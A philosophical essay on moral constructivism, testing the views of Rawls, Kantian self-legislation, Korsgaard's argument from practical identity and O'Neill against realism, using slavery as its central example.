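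The original position is a thought experiment that models this conception. Imaginary representatives of the citizens choose principles for society's main institutions. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about psychology and economics but not the race, class, talents, religion or aims of the people they represent. Each tries only to do well for her own client, but the veil makes the outcome fair because nobody can tailor a principle to her client's advantage. The representatives still need some basis for choosing, so Rawls has them seek "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need to develop and use their moral powers, whatever else they want.

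The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) explains that the parties choose principles in two stages. Each party first compares principles by how well her client would do under them. The parties then ask whether people who grew up under the chosen principles would come to share them and be motivated by them. They also assume that everyone will know the principles, which excludes any principle that works only if officials follow it in secret.

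Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties and has priority over the second. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

Suppose someone proposes a principle permitting the enslavement of a tenth of the population, because it would make everybody else richer. A planter who knows he is white and owns land may well favour it. A party behind the veil doesn't know whether her client will own slaves or be enslaved. She might still be tempted to gamble, since nine people in ten would gain. The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational parties would treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone and maximise average welfare. On that view, they would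 reject the proposal only if the enslaved lost more in total than everyone else gained.

Rawls denies that the parties may assume they are equally likely to end up in any social position just because they don't know which one they will hold. He also denies that the possible gain is comparable to the possible loss. A slave cannot live by her own view of what is worthwhile or make claims on others, so the party would risk the powers she is there to protect in return for extra income. The proposal also fails at the second stage, because people raised in slavery could hardly come to see the principle as fair and willingly support it.

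This reasoning depends heavily on the conception of the person. If the parties cared only about income, the gamble might look attractive again, and the veil alone would not rule out slavery. Rawls can accept this, since he intends the original position to show what follows from regarding people as free and equal.

### "There are no moral facts"

The most quoted claim in the lectures is that "there are no moral facts" independent of the procedure that produces the principles. The parties do not discover what is just, because there are no facts about what is just until the procedure produces principles.

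Rawls distinguishes between two sorts of procedure. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and the rules of evidence are good if they usually lead juries to the right answer. When people gamble on fair terms, no distribution of the winnings is the right one beforehand, and whatever they end up with is fair because the game was fair. The realists Rawls calls "rational intuitionists" think moral reasoning is like a trial. Rawls's constructivist thinks it is more like the fair game, except that gamblers must actually play, whereas nobody has ever been in the original position.

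Slaveholders sold children away from their parents. On the 1980 view, this fact is a reason of justice against slavery only because principles that the parties would choose make it one. Many people will think this is the wrong way round, and that fair-minded people would reject slavery *because* of what it does to children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the general idea by analogy with a speed limit, which can give drivers a new reason to slow down because of the procedure by which a legislature passed it. Moral principles, unlike speed limits, apply without being enacted, so Rawls is not committed to saying that slavery became unjust when he published his theory. The analogy shows that a principle can turn a fact into a reason, but not that selling children counts against slavery only because of a principle.

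Rawls never claimed to construct everything. In his second major book, *Political Liberalism* (1993), he says that "we must have some material, as it were, from which to begin". He constructs only the principles of justice, and with them the standing of ordinary facts as reasons of justice. He takes the facts themselves as given, along with the conceptions of the person and of society and the standards of rational and reasonable conduct. Nor does he construct the procedure, which he says is "simply laid out". (Critics ask whether the conception of the person is already a value, and so whether the most important value is one that Rawls has not constructed.)

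Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, points to passages in the same lectures that seem to conflict even with the claim about moral facts. Rawls says that the search for reasonable grounds of agreement "replaces the search for moral truth", and that his principles are the ones "most reasonable for us". Near the end he adds that he has been describing constructivism and has not tried to show that rational intuitionism is mistaken.

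Jezzi reconciles these passages by appealing to Rawls's description of his subject as "moral theory", the comparison of different moral outlooks without first settling which is true. On this reading, Rawls works out how people would treat one another if they recognised no authority beyond their own practical reasoning. Jezzi argues that seeing oneself this way hardly makes sense unless moral realism is false. Rawls links this self-conception to the rejection of realism through Kant's idea of autonomy. He takes Kant to hold that reason governs itself only if no moral order exists prior to our conception of ourselves as reasonable and rational.

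A realist need not accept this, since mathematicians don't lose their independence by recognising theorems they did not make true. The lectures therefore clearly describe a rival to realism but offer little argument for preferring it.

### Who makes the moral law?

If people give themselves the moral law, it may seem that they can also repeal it, and that a slaveholder who never adopted it has done nothing wrong. In a 2019 article, Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek described a version of this problem as a paradox. The moral law is supposed to bind everyone unconditionally, but if its authority comes from our legislating it, it binds us only if we legislate it. They argued that Kant avoids the paradox because he never claims that we legislate the supreme principle of morality. On their reading, that principle is a basic a priori principle of practical reason, one that does not rest on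 experience. We legislate the more specific laws that follow from it, such as the duty to promote other people's happiness.

Bernstein (2023) replies in *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism* that Rawls had already read Kant this way. In Rawls's lectures on Kant, the supreme principle comes from practical reason itself, and only the particular duties of justice and virtue are constructed. Rawls's Kant therefore doesn't hold the voluntarist view that an act of will creates moral authority. He isn't a realist either, because he recognises no order of values independent of practical reason.

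The dispute was smaller than it first appeared. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, replies that she and Willaschek were describing Rawls's own constructivism, not criticising his interpretation of Kant. She welcomes most of what Bernstein reports. Her main remaining disagreement is with Rawls, who treats the a priori status of the supreme principle as marginal, while she thinks Kant's whole project depends on it.

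On both readings, a Kantian can say that the slaveholder is bound whether or not he has accepted anything. But both also bring Kantian constructivism closer to realism. If nobody makes the highest principle of morality, the constructivist has to explain how a principle that belongs to reason differs from a truth that reason discovers.

### Political Liberalism and the decision not to say

By 1993 Rawls had changed his mind about how much a theory of justice should try to establish. O'Neill (2015), in *Constructivism in Rawls and Kant*, traces how Rawls's understanding of both "constructive" and "Kantian" shifted over three decades. The change in *Political Liberalism* has a practical motive. Rawls thinks that wherever people are free to think and worship as they like, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. He concludes that a society cannot protect these freedoms,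 unite its citizens around shared principles and also govern itself by the whole truth about morality, so he gives up the third aim.

A citizen might abhor slavery because she believes God made all people equal. If the official case against slavery rested on Kant's doctrine of autonomy, she would have to reject the case while agreeing with its conclusion. Rawls therefore begins with ideas he finds in the public culture of democracies, such as citizens as free and equal, and with settled convictions. His examples of these convictions are religious toleration and the rejection of slavery.

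The judgment that slavery is unjust is now one of the theory's starting points as well as one of its conclusions. This need not be a vicious circle. Rawls uses reflective equilibrium to decide how to describe the original position, and a description that led the parties to accept slavery would need revising. Brink, in *Rawlsian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, notes that in 1971 Rawls had defended his two principles both by their coherence with our other beliefs and by the hypothetical contract. But realists can use reflective equilibrium too, so it doesn't support the claim that the procedure is what *makes* slavery unjust.

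In *Political Liberalism* Rawls no longer needs his 1980 claim that there are no moral facts apart from the construction. He still holds that a judgement is correct because it results from a reasonable procedure, but he leaves open whether anything else also makes it correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism* still describes his view in the 1980 terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the weaker claim to be his considered position, a reading that fits his aims much better. Rawls says that a rational intuitionist could accept the same principles and add that they are true of an independent order of values, which he neither affirms nor denies.

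Rawls calls his principles reasonable and declines to say whether they are true. It is hard to see what he gains by this. On the minimalist theory of truth, calling a claim true commits the speaker to nothing beyond the claim itself. At least on that theory, someone who asserts that slavery is unjust but won't call this true seems to be withholding something she has already granted.

Rawls can't avoid metaethics completely. Some philosophers hold that a judgement is objective only if it has the right kind of cause, as when a tree in the garden helps to cause the belief that it is there. Rawls rejects this requirement for moral judgements because he thinks strong enough reasons are all that anyone asks for. His view of objectivity is controversial, but it doesn't separate him from all realists. Enoch, a realist, also has to reject the requirement because he thinks normative facts cause nothing.

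Rawls values shared principles partly because citizens who can justify their institutions to one another enjoy a kind of civic friendship. A critic may also object that this benefit of agreeing on principles doesn't show that they are correct, just as the benefits of believing in God that Pascal's wager appeals to don't show that God exists. This would be a serious problem if Rawls were still saying what justice ultimately is, but it matters less once he is looking for terms that citizens with different philosophies can all accept.

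### Is Rawls already a contextualist?

Maclure thinks that Rawls, having set metaphysics aside, falls back on a form of moral contextualism, because he draws his conceptions of the person and of society from the political culture of liberal democracies. There is good evidence for this reading, since Rawls writes that the objective point of view "must always be from somewhere" and that practical reason as such has no point of view. The idea was already present before 1993 in the Dewey Lectures, where his principles were the most reasonable ones for people who see themselves as members of a democratic society.

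In his article *Political Liberalism*, which shares its main title with Rawls's book, Forst argues instead that Rawls justifies his conception of justice by principles and ideas of practical reason alone. This conception has to be independent of religious and philosophical doctrines because it determines which of them count as reasonable.

The two readings conflict less if one separates where Rawls finds his ideas from what he thinks makes them valid. He clearly finds them in democratic culture, but it doesn't follow that slavery would be just in a society whose culture had no idea of equality. Rawls doesn't say that it would be, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he counts freedom from slavery among the human rights that bind every society, liberal or not. Contextual constructivism is a claim about what values are, and Rawls has declined to make such a claim. He is a contextualist about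 where public justification should begin, which is compatible with realism.

It is therefore a mistake to cite the later Rawls as an opponent of moral realism. Maclure accepts Rawls's restraint as part of a theory of how citizens should justify laws to one another, but objects that Rawls confuses the legislator's point of view with the philosopher's. Someone can want laws to rest on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept and still ask, as a philosopher, what values are. This objection seems right, so anyone who wants a constructivist answer has to go back to Rawls's 1980 claim.

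### Are procedures too empty?

Hegel objected to Kant that a purely formal test of principles forbids nothing until someone gives it content. Kant had argued that nobody can will a world in which everyone keeps money entrusted to them whenever the owner cannot prove the deposit, because people would stop entrusting money to each other. Hegel replied that a world without deposits, or without property at all, involves no contradiction. Only someone who already thinks there ought to be property can use the test to rule out keeping the money.

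Rawls's version of Kant's test, as Bernstein sets it out, has four steps:

1. State what you intend to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.
2. Turn this into a rule for everyone.
3. Imagine that everyone follows the rule as if by a law of nature.
4. Work out what society would be like once the effects had settled down.

You may act on a rule only if you could still intend to do so as a member of a society in which everyone follows it, and could also will that society itself. A planter might seem to pass this test by choosing a rule that would never make him a victim, such as enslaving people of African descent whenever it is profitable. In his lectures on Kant, Rawls requires the planter to reason as if he did not know his own place in that society. This added requirement, which is very like the veil of ignorance, is why the test condemns slavery.

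Abortion is a harder case. Maclure says that in such cases people on opposing sides can often each claim that their reasons are universalisable, so the procedure only moves the disagreement to a higher level of abstraction. The original position has the same problem. If the parties represent fetuses as well as people already born, they have a strong reason to restrict abortion. If they represent only people already born, they will give great weight to those people's interest in controlling their own bodies. The veil hides from the parties which person they represent, but it cannot determine who is entitled to a representative. That question is easier to answer in the case of slavery, because enslaved people plainly have both moral powers, whatever slaveholders said.

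Rawls accepts part of the objection. Bernstein reports that Rawls requires Kant's procedure to have enough structure to sort a suitable range of principles into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Rawls also insists that the procedure is not an algorithm, and that it guides a capacity for judgement that people have already acquired by growing up in a society. He concedes that it cannot generate the whole content of a reasonable moral doctrine. When he discusses abortion in *Political Liberalism*, he weighs respect for human life, the continuation of society over time and the equality of women, rather than putting the question to the parties in the original position. He concludes in favour of a right to abortion in the first three months, but later explained that this was his opinion and not an argument.

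The emptiness objection is not very damaging as a complaint about method, since no other moral theory settles abortion to everyone's satisfaction either. It has more force against the claim that moral facts exist only as results of the procedure, because there would then be no fact about what is right where the procedure gives no result. Someone who is sure that abortion is either permissible or not, even if nobody can prove which, has some reason to prefer realism.

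T. M. Scanlon avoids emptiness by building more into his procedure from the start. His test of reasonable rejection has no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are, and they share the aim of finding principles that others could not reasonably reject. A slaveholder can object that abolition would ruin him, but an enslaved person's objection to being owned is so much stronger that the slaveholder cannot reasonably reject a principle forbidding slavery. Scanlon applies the test to what people owe each other in general, whereas Rawls confines the original position to political justice.

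But to compare the two objections, one must already know how strong each is, and for this Scanlon relies on his realism about reasons. His constructivism covers only right and wrong. It has plenty of content, but someone who rejects realism altogether cannot accept Scanlon's whole view as it stands.

### Testing values and creating them

Maclure grants that procedures like these are powerful aids to moral reasoning, but objects to treating them as the source of values. He argues that passing such a test at best helps validate principles such as equality, freedom and dignity, which had already emerged in particular historical settings. People were fighting slavery in the name of equality long before Rawls described the original position.

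A Rawlsian can answer that this confuses how people came to value equality with what makes it correct to condemn slavery. The first is certainly a matter of history, and the history of abolition explains why most people now reject slavery. But that history doesn't obviously explain why the slaveholders were wrong. A procedure can explain why, even if nobody had thought of it at the time, because what free and equal people would agree to does not depend on when a philosopher first asks.

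This is a good defence of the claim that the *principles* are constructed. It doesn't show that the equality of persons is constructed, because Rawls builds equality into the procedure. His argument against slavery relies on it at every step, from the veil of ignorance to the weight the parties give to the moral powers of the people they represent. Maclure's objection therefore succeeds against equality, and Rawls concedes as much when he lists what he has not constructed. If equality has authority only because democratic societies have come to accept it, Maclure is right about where the value comes from. A Kantian who wants to avoid this conclusion has to show that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to equality.

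## Korsgaard and O'Neill on values required by reason itself

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who studied with Rawls, tries to show this. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she argues that anyone who acts for a reason is committed to the value of humanity, first in herself and then in everyone else. If the argument works, the slaveholder is already committed to the equality he denies, whatever his society thinks. Korsgaard prepares for this argument by arguing that realists cannot explain why morality has authority over us.

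### Why a fact about wrongness might not bind anyone

Korsgaard asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on people, which she calls "the normative question". Explaining how people came to have moral beliefs would not answer it. For example, Bernard Mandeville suggested in the eighteenth century that politicians had invented virtue to control people. Someone who came to believe this would understand where her sense of duty came from, but would probably stop acting on it.

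The question is most pressing when morality requires something hard. Suppose a woman in Virginia in the 1850s is hiding a man who has escaped from slavery, and may lose everything if his pursuers find him. She asks whether she really has to do this. A realist can explain why morality requires it, but she may already accept that it does and be asking why she should do what morality requires. Korsgaard thinks the realist can only add that it is *true* that she ought to.

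Korsgaard traces this difficulty to a regress. If we should do what is right because God commands it, we can ask why we should obey God, and if the answer is that we owe him gratitude, we can ask why we should be grateful. Realists end the series by declaring that some actions are obligatory in themselves. Korsgaard compares this to the argument that, since everything else depends on something for its existence, there must be a being that exists necessarily, namely God. Hume replied that the argument doesn't rule out that the necessary being is the material universe. She thinks realists likewise see that the justifications must end somewhere, and place the end at the duties they already believed in. Their belief in moral facts rests on their confidence that they have obligations, so it cannot restore that confidence in someone who has lost it.

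The complaint fairly describes what realists can offer the woman in Virginia, but it is less clearly an objection to realism as an account of what makes moral claims true. If someone doubts that evidence is a reason to believe anything, no amount of evidence will persuade him, but he still ought to believe what the evidence supports. A moral requirement might similarly bind a person whom nobody can convince. Non-naturalists such as Enoch openly say that nothing more basic explains the authority of the most general moral truths, and Korsgaard has to show that her own explanation has a better stopping point.

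Korsgaard also thinks that realists misunderstand what moral concepts are for. On the realists' view, people have these concepts because they have noticed some normative facts, "as it were wafting by", and living well means applying that knowledge. Korsgaard thinks people have words like "right" and "good" because they can reflect on what they are inclined to do and so have to decide whether to do it. The words stand for whatever would solve that problem.

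Scanlon calls this picture of realism a caricature. On his relational view, a reason is always a reason for someone, so nobody has to explain how a reason unattached to anyone comes to apply to a particular person. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that Scanlon still bases the authority of reasons on something objective. In her view, a reason has authority for a person because she makes acting on it a law for herself. Scanlon would presumably say that she makes it a law because she sees that it is a reason. Neither seems able to persuade the other without assuming the point in dispute.

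### Right answers without prior facts

Korsgaard distinguishes two meanings of "realism" about morality. Procedural realists hold that moral questions have right and wrong answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Substantive realists hold that those procedures are correct because they track moral facts that exist independently of the procedures. Only substantive realists are realists in the stricter sense that distinguishes realism from constructivism. Procedural realism excludes very little. Even someone who thinks the correct answer to "How should I live?" is "Just as you like" is a procedural realist, because on that view people who deny themselves things out of duty are making a mistake.

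Korsgaard's model is the principle that anyone who wills an end has a reason to take the means to it. Few people think this principle describes a special normative part of the universe. Korsgaard, following Kant, derives it from what willing is. To will an end, unlike merely wishing for it, is to set oneself to bring it about, which involves using the available means. A person who wills to cross a river therefore has a reason to find a boat. Kant hoped to derive moral requirements from the nature of the will in a similar way.

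Such requirements would depend on minds but not on what anyone decides. In *Kant on the Moral Ontology of Constructivism and Realism*, Formosa contrasts them with money. An individual can be wrong about what counts as money, but if everybody decided to treat pebbles as money, pebbles would be money. But a society that collectively decides that slavery is right can still be mistaken. On Formosa's reading, Kant can say this because he builds moral norms out of what all rational agents *could* will together, and no actual group's decision can change that.

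Scholars disagree about whether Kant was a constructivist or a realist, partly because his formulations of the categorical imperative support different readings. Formosa, in *Is Kant a Moral Constructivist or a Moral Realist?*, explains that realist readers start from the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat persons always as ends and never merely as means. Kant seems to argue there that there can be a categorical imperative only if something has absolute worth, and that persons have this worth. Constructivist readers start from the test of universal law, or from the "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members make laws for themselves. They add that Kant rejects any morality in which the will takes its law from a property of its objects. Realists answer that the theories he explicitly rejects appeal to self-interest, sympathy, perfection or God's will, not to the worth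 of persons. They also cite his claim that we are immediately conscious of the moral law as a "fact of reason". Some of the disagreement is verbal, since Kant plainly thought that some moral judgements are true, which is all that some philosophers mean by realism. Formosa concludes that Kant derives the value of persons from practical reason, but does not make the moral law depend on any actual act of will. Garcia (2022), in *Three Rival Versions of Kantian Constructivism*, calls Kant a "rationalist constructivist" and hopes that this will bring the two sides closer.

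### From needing a reason to valuing everyone

Korsgaard thinks that other animals act on their desires without reflecting on them, but a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. The strength of the desire does not answer that question, so she needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on. If she is free, nobody else can impose that principle on her. Kant concludes that a free will must give itself a law.

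This leaves the content of the law open. Korsgaard separates two principles that Kant treats as one. The categorical imperative, as she uses the term, requires only that a person act on principles she could will as laws. The moral law requires her to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system of cooperation. A person might satisfy the categorical imperative by treating whatever she wants at the moment as a reason, or by always serving her own long-term interests. Korsgaard therefore concedes part of the old charge that Kant's principle is empty, and she needs another argument to get from the categorical imperative to the moral law.

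Korsgaard finds it in what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend, a psychiatrist or a Christian. People's reasons express these identities, and their obligations come from what the identities forbid. A psychiatrist who would never reveal a patient's secrets may simply say that a psychiatrist doesn't do that. Korsgaard takes "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" to mean that the act would destroy the person the speaker values being.

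The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. A reflective agent can question any desire, so she cannot act on one without taking it to be a reason.
2. What she takes to be a reason depends on some practical identity.
3. So she must treat some practical identity as having authority over her.
4. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning that she is a reflective animal who has to act on reasons.
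5. So if she treats any practical identity as having authority, she must value her own humanity, which is the source of her need for one.
6. Reasons are public, so if her humanity is a source of reasons for other people, theirs is a source of reasons for her.
7. So she must value the humanity of everyone.

Suppose a planter values himself as a gentleman and the head of an old family. These identities give him reasons to keep up the estate, and he buys people to work on it. If Korsgaard is right, he can take those reasons seriously only because he thinks it matters whether human beings live up to their conceptions of themselves. The people he buys are human beings in the same sense, so he is committed to valuing something in them that he destroys by owning them.

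### The Mafioso's obligations

G. A. Cohen, one of the commentators on Korsgaard's lectures, objected that a Mafioso has a practical identity too. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When he is tempted to shirk some hideous task, he may tell himself that he couldn't live with himself if he did. On Korsgaard's account this looks just like an obligation, but most people would say he has no such obligation.

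Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. She thinks reflection has its own rule, to continue until no further question arises. He can ask why it matters that he should be a good Mafioso, and if he pursues the question he will arrive at the value of his humanity, and then at morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he cannot justify his conduct by universal principles and so, on her view, fails as a rational agent.

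But Korsgaard does not say that his original obligation disappears. She allows that the laws of less fundamental identities continue to exist, and that more fundamental laws need not always override them. So a planter who had promised his neighbours to return fugitives would seem to have a real obligation to do so, in conflict with his obligation to the fugitives. Some philosophers could accept this, as they accept that promises to do wrong have a little weight. It is still a surprising result for a theory meant to explain the authority of morality, and the rest of the argument must show that morality should take priority.

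Korsgaard also accepts that practical identities vary with history. People who thought in terms of sin identified themselves with a soul in the eyes of God, and people who thought in terms of dishonour identified themselves with their reputation in a small social world. She says the idea that one's identity lies in one's relation to humanity as a whole belongs to the world the Enlightenment brought about. This is close to what a contextual constructivist would say.

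But she denies that it leads to a thoroughgoing relativism. Communitarians argue that people need ties to particular communities and traditions, and that a life without them is meaningless. Korsgaard points out that this is a claim about what *all* human beings need. Someone who urges it is pleading on behalf of human beings in general, and so treats being human as a source of reasons. This is a good reply to communitarians who present their view as a moral ideal. It doesn't apply to a contextual constructivist who only reports that people get their values from shared practices, because someone who reports this isn't pleading on anyone's behalf.

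### Must the source of value be valuable?

Step 5 has attracted the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, among others, with the objection that what makes a thing valuable need not be valuable itself. A vaccine would be worthless if there were no disease, but this doesn't make the disease valuable. Human choice might likewise be a condition of all value without being valuable itself.

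In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard replies that she doesn't need the general claim that conditions of value are valuable. Valuing a person, she says, largely consists in treating that person's interests or choices as worth promoting or respecting. Someone who pursues an end only because it matters to her already treats her own interests or choices this way. Pursuing the end is therefore a way of valuing herself, and she doesn't have to infer her own value from the value of her ends.

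This answers the objection about vaccines and diseases, since nobody values a disease by using a vaccine. It works best for ends like learning the piano, where someone might well say "because I want to". Many ends are different. For example, a father who gets up at night for his crying baby would say that he does it because the baby is in distress, and that this would matter even if he didn't care. A realist will accept his explanation. Korsgaard starts from Kant's view that the things we desire have no value apart from our interest in them, and a realist has no reason to grant this. Step 5 therefore depends on her having already refuted realism, so she cannot use it as additional evidence against realism.

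A similar problem arises when Korsgaard concludes that human beings *are* valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true". In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) examines her argument as a transcendental argument, which starts from something we undoubtedly do and infers what must be true for us to be able to do it. A familiar worry is that such arguments may establish only what we have to believe. Perhaps no one can act without valuing her own humanity, much as no one can deliberate without believing that more than one option is open, but either belief could be false. Korsgaard can answer that, for a constructivist, being valuable just is being something that valuing agents are committed to valuing, but this answers the worry only for those who accept constructivism.

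In *Valuing humanity*, Stern and Watts (2019) draw on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to argue that Korsgaard goes too far in giving humanity absolute value, but that her argument needs this claim to work. The 2021 reply makes the difficulty easier to see. A person who takes his own interests seriously values himself in a fairly ordinary sense. But to condemn slavery however profitable it is, Korsgaard needs a value that no amount of profit could outweigh, and she cannot get this merely from the fact that people act on what matters to them.

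*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* extends the criticism to the earlier stage of her case, where she argues from freedom to the categorical imperative. It concludes that neither this argument nor the later one can provide the foundation she wants. Korsgaard's defenders have tried to repair her arguments. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) proposes a modified account of why autonomous choice has objective value, meant to avoid objections by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton.

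### Are reasons private?

Even if the planter accepts that he must value his own humanity, he may still ask why he must value anyone else's. Consistency requires him to admit that an enslaved woman's humanity gives *her* reasons, including reasons to escape, but it doesn't obviously require him to treat her reasons as his own. Similarly, a chess player can fully understand her opponent's reason to win without having any reason to help him.

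Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough. She argues that reasons cannot be private, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a private language. If a word referred to a sensation that only one person could ever know about, any use that seemed right to him would be right, so the idea of a right use would mean nothing. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, require someone to lay down a law and someone who could fail to follow it. Within one person, these are the thinking self and the acting self. But if a person can bind himself in this way, he must also be able to bind others, and they must be able to bind him.

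She supports this with everyday examples. If someone calls your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring her, and you will probably feel that you owe her an excuse. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to work out a single decision together. If reasons were private, each would have to decide alone and announce the result, again and again, until their decisions happened to match. Korsgaard's most important example is a victim who asks her tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it and would think that the other person had an obligation to stop. If he is just one person among others, the same obligation applies to him. He could escape this conclusion only by hearing her words as mere noise, which he cannot do if he knows the language.

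This is more persuasive in the case of slavery than it might seem in the abstract. Slaveholders relied on their orders and threats being understood, so they couldn't run a plantation without treating the people they enslaved as creatures who could follow reasons. But someone can recognise that another person has reasons without giving those reasons weight. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that it must be possible to *communicate* a reason, and the chess players can do that. As Korsgaard herself anticipates, an egoist can also say that the discomfort of ignoring a cry for help is a deep fact about human psychology but creates no obligation.

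In 2021 Korsgaard takes a different approach. She now thinks that humanity is more like citizenship than intelligence. People could value and preserve their own intelligence without caring about anyone else's, but if I claim the right to vote because I am a citizen, I cannot sensibly deny that your citizenship gives you the same right. Likewise, when people treat their own ends as good because they have chosen them, they claim a standing as lawmakers that anyone else with the same capacity must share. She adds that people who pursue their own good also treat how life goes for a creature with interests as important, and that this status extends to other animals.

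The comparison with citizenship is helpful, but it may assume too much. Citizens have the same rights because public rules grant them. The planter can think of his authority over his own life as simply his, rather than as an office he holds under rules common to everyone, and in Virginia the public rules favored him. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs to show that claiming a reason is always claiming a standing under a common law, as the argument about private reasons was supposed to do.

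In *Korsgaard’s Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, de Maagt (2018) turns to Korsgaard's argument "from the sufficiency of agency" after rejecting her argument from the publicity of reasons. De Maagt finds it more promising but concludes that it also fails to justify a principle that binds everyone unconditionally. De Maagt attributes the failure mostly to Korsgaard's version, so other Kantians might do better.

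### What makes a house a house

Korsgaard's later work relies more heavily on the idea of a constitutive norm, a standard that something must at least partly meet to be the kind of thing it is. A house, for example, is a shelter people can live in. Four walls with no roof and no way in are not a house, and a house with a leaky roof is a bad one. We need no further argument that a house *ought* to keep out the rain, because that standard comes with being a house.

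The idea was already in the lectures. Korsgaard takes from Aristotle the view that a house's form is the arrangement of parts that enables it to give shelter. The principle on which someone acts also has parts, an act and a purpose, and can be well or badly put together. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon. It is wrong for him to keep it because he wants it, but right to keep it because its owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. It would also be fine for him to keep his own weapon because he wants it. The difference depends on whether the act and the purpose fit together in a principle that the agent could will as a law, not on either one alone.

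Constitutivists ground the authority of reasons in what it is to be an agent. On Korsgaard's version, an agent is something that brings things about under its own direction. To bring things about, it has to take the means to its ends, and to direct itself, it has to act on principles that it can will as universal laws. Unlike a house, an agent makes itself what it is by following these norms. This would be a better stopping point for the regress than the realist's, since a person who asks why she should follow the norms of agency is asking about something she is already doing.

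But if an agent had to satisfy the norms completely, nobody could act wrongly, because anyone who broke them would not be acting. The words "at least partly" in the definition avoid this result, so Korsgaard can say that the slaveholder acts, but defectively, as a leaking house shelters people badly. She finds a similar fault in Hobbes, because if a sovereign's authority consists only in his power to punish, an unpunished crime was never a crime.

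It is hard to believe that what was wrong with slaveholders was a defect in their agency. Many of them planned harvests years ahead, kept careful accounts and stuck to their principles under pressure. They seem to have been competent agents, and their competence may have made things worse for their victims. Korsgaard can say that they lacked a deeper unity because their principles could not survive full reflection, but to show this she needs the argument from practical identity to humanity, which has disputed steps.

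### Agents and shmagents

Enoch has a more general objection. Suppose constitutivists are right that nobody can be an agent without following certain norms. Someone could reply that he is content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aims that constitutivists build into agency. The rules of chess determine what counts as playing chess, but they don't give anyone a reason to play it instead of a slightly different game. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise matter only if there is a reason to be an agent, and facts about what agency is cannot supply that reason.

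The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero have defended versions of this reply. A person can stop playing chess, but stopping is something she does as an agent, and so is whatever she does next. Even "Why should I be an agent?" is a request for reasons, and someone who asks for reasons and weighs the answers is exercising agency. The supposed shmagent who asks this question is therefore an agent.

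In "Shmagency Revisited", a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics*, Enoch replies that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give you a reason to do it well. If you found that you couldn't stop playing chess, you might still see no reason to care about checkmate. Ordinary agents can raise the objection themselves, so it doesn't require a real shmagent. They can notice that the constitutivist has moved from what they cannot help doing to what they ought to do, and ask what justifies the move.

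Some philosophers think both sides have misunderstood the problem. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that they have looked in the wrong place for the authority of agency's constitutive norm, and so have greatly overestimated the objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. But her reasons come from the child's needs, which a realist could readily cite, and a constitutivist still has to explain how agency alone gives rise to reasons.

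Constitutivists also run into trouble when they try to derive morality from inescapable norms. The norms that nobody can avoid probably require little, such as taking some means to some ends and having some view about what is worth doing. Slaveholders met those norms. A norm that requires respect for every rational being would condemn slavery, but slaveholders acted for generations without following it. Street argues on similar grounds that a perfectly consistent agent could value cruelty. Korsgaard has to show that the minimal norms commit people to respecting every rational being, and she hasn't yet shown this with the argument for the value of humanity.

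### O'Neill and reasons that others can follow

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who also studied with Rawls, tries to reach Kantian conclusions from more modest premises, without transcendental arguments or idealised accounts of rational agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she begins with people who are finite and depend on one another. They make mistakes and can easily hurt each other, and neither instinct nor providence coordinates what they do. To reason together at all, such people must offer considerations that the others can follow.

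O'Neill thinks this requirement rules out a good deal, even though it sounds very weak. A group of agents cannot coherently adopt principles that would destroy or undermine the agency of any of its members, so they must reject principles of harming, coercing and deceiving others. A planter can act on the principle of coercing people for profit, but he cannot offer it as a principle for everyone, because the people he coerces lose the agency they would need to act on it. O'Neill reaches this conclusion without asking whether the planter values his own humanity, so the objections to step 5 of Korsgaard's argument do not affect hers.

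Her argument leaves many moral questions open, as she acknowledges. It may show that people should reject a principle of indifference to others without establishing how much help a particular stranger can expect. Little also follows from it about beings who cannot reason with anyone, such as infants, without further premises about them.

A more serious difficulty is that "follow" has two senses. An enslaved man could follow the planter's reasoning in that he could understand every step, but he could not adopt the planter's principle and act on it. Plausibly, nobody can offer a reason that others cannot understand. But only a stronger requirement excludes slavery, namely that nobody can have a reason unless everybody could act on the same principle, and this is much less obvious.

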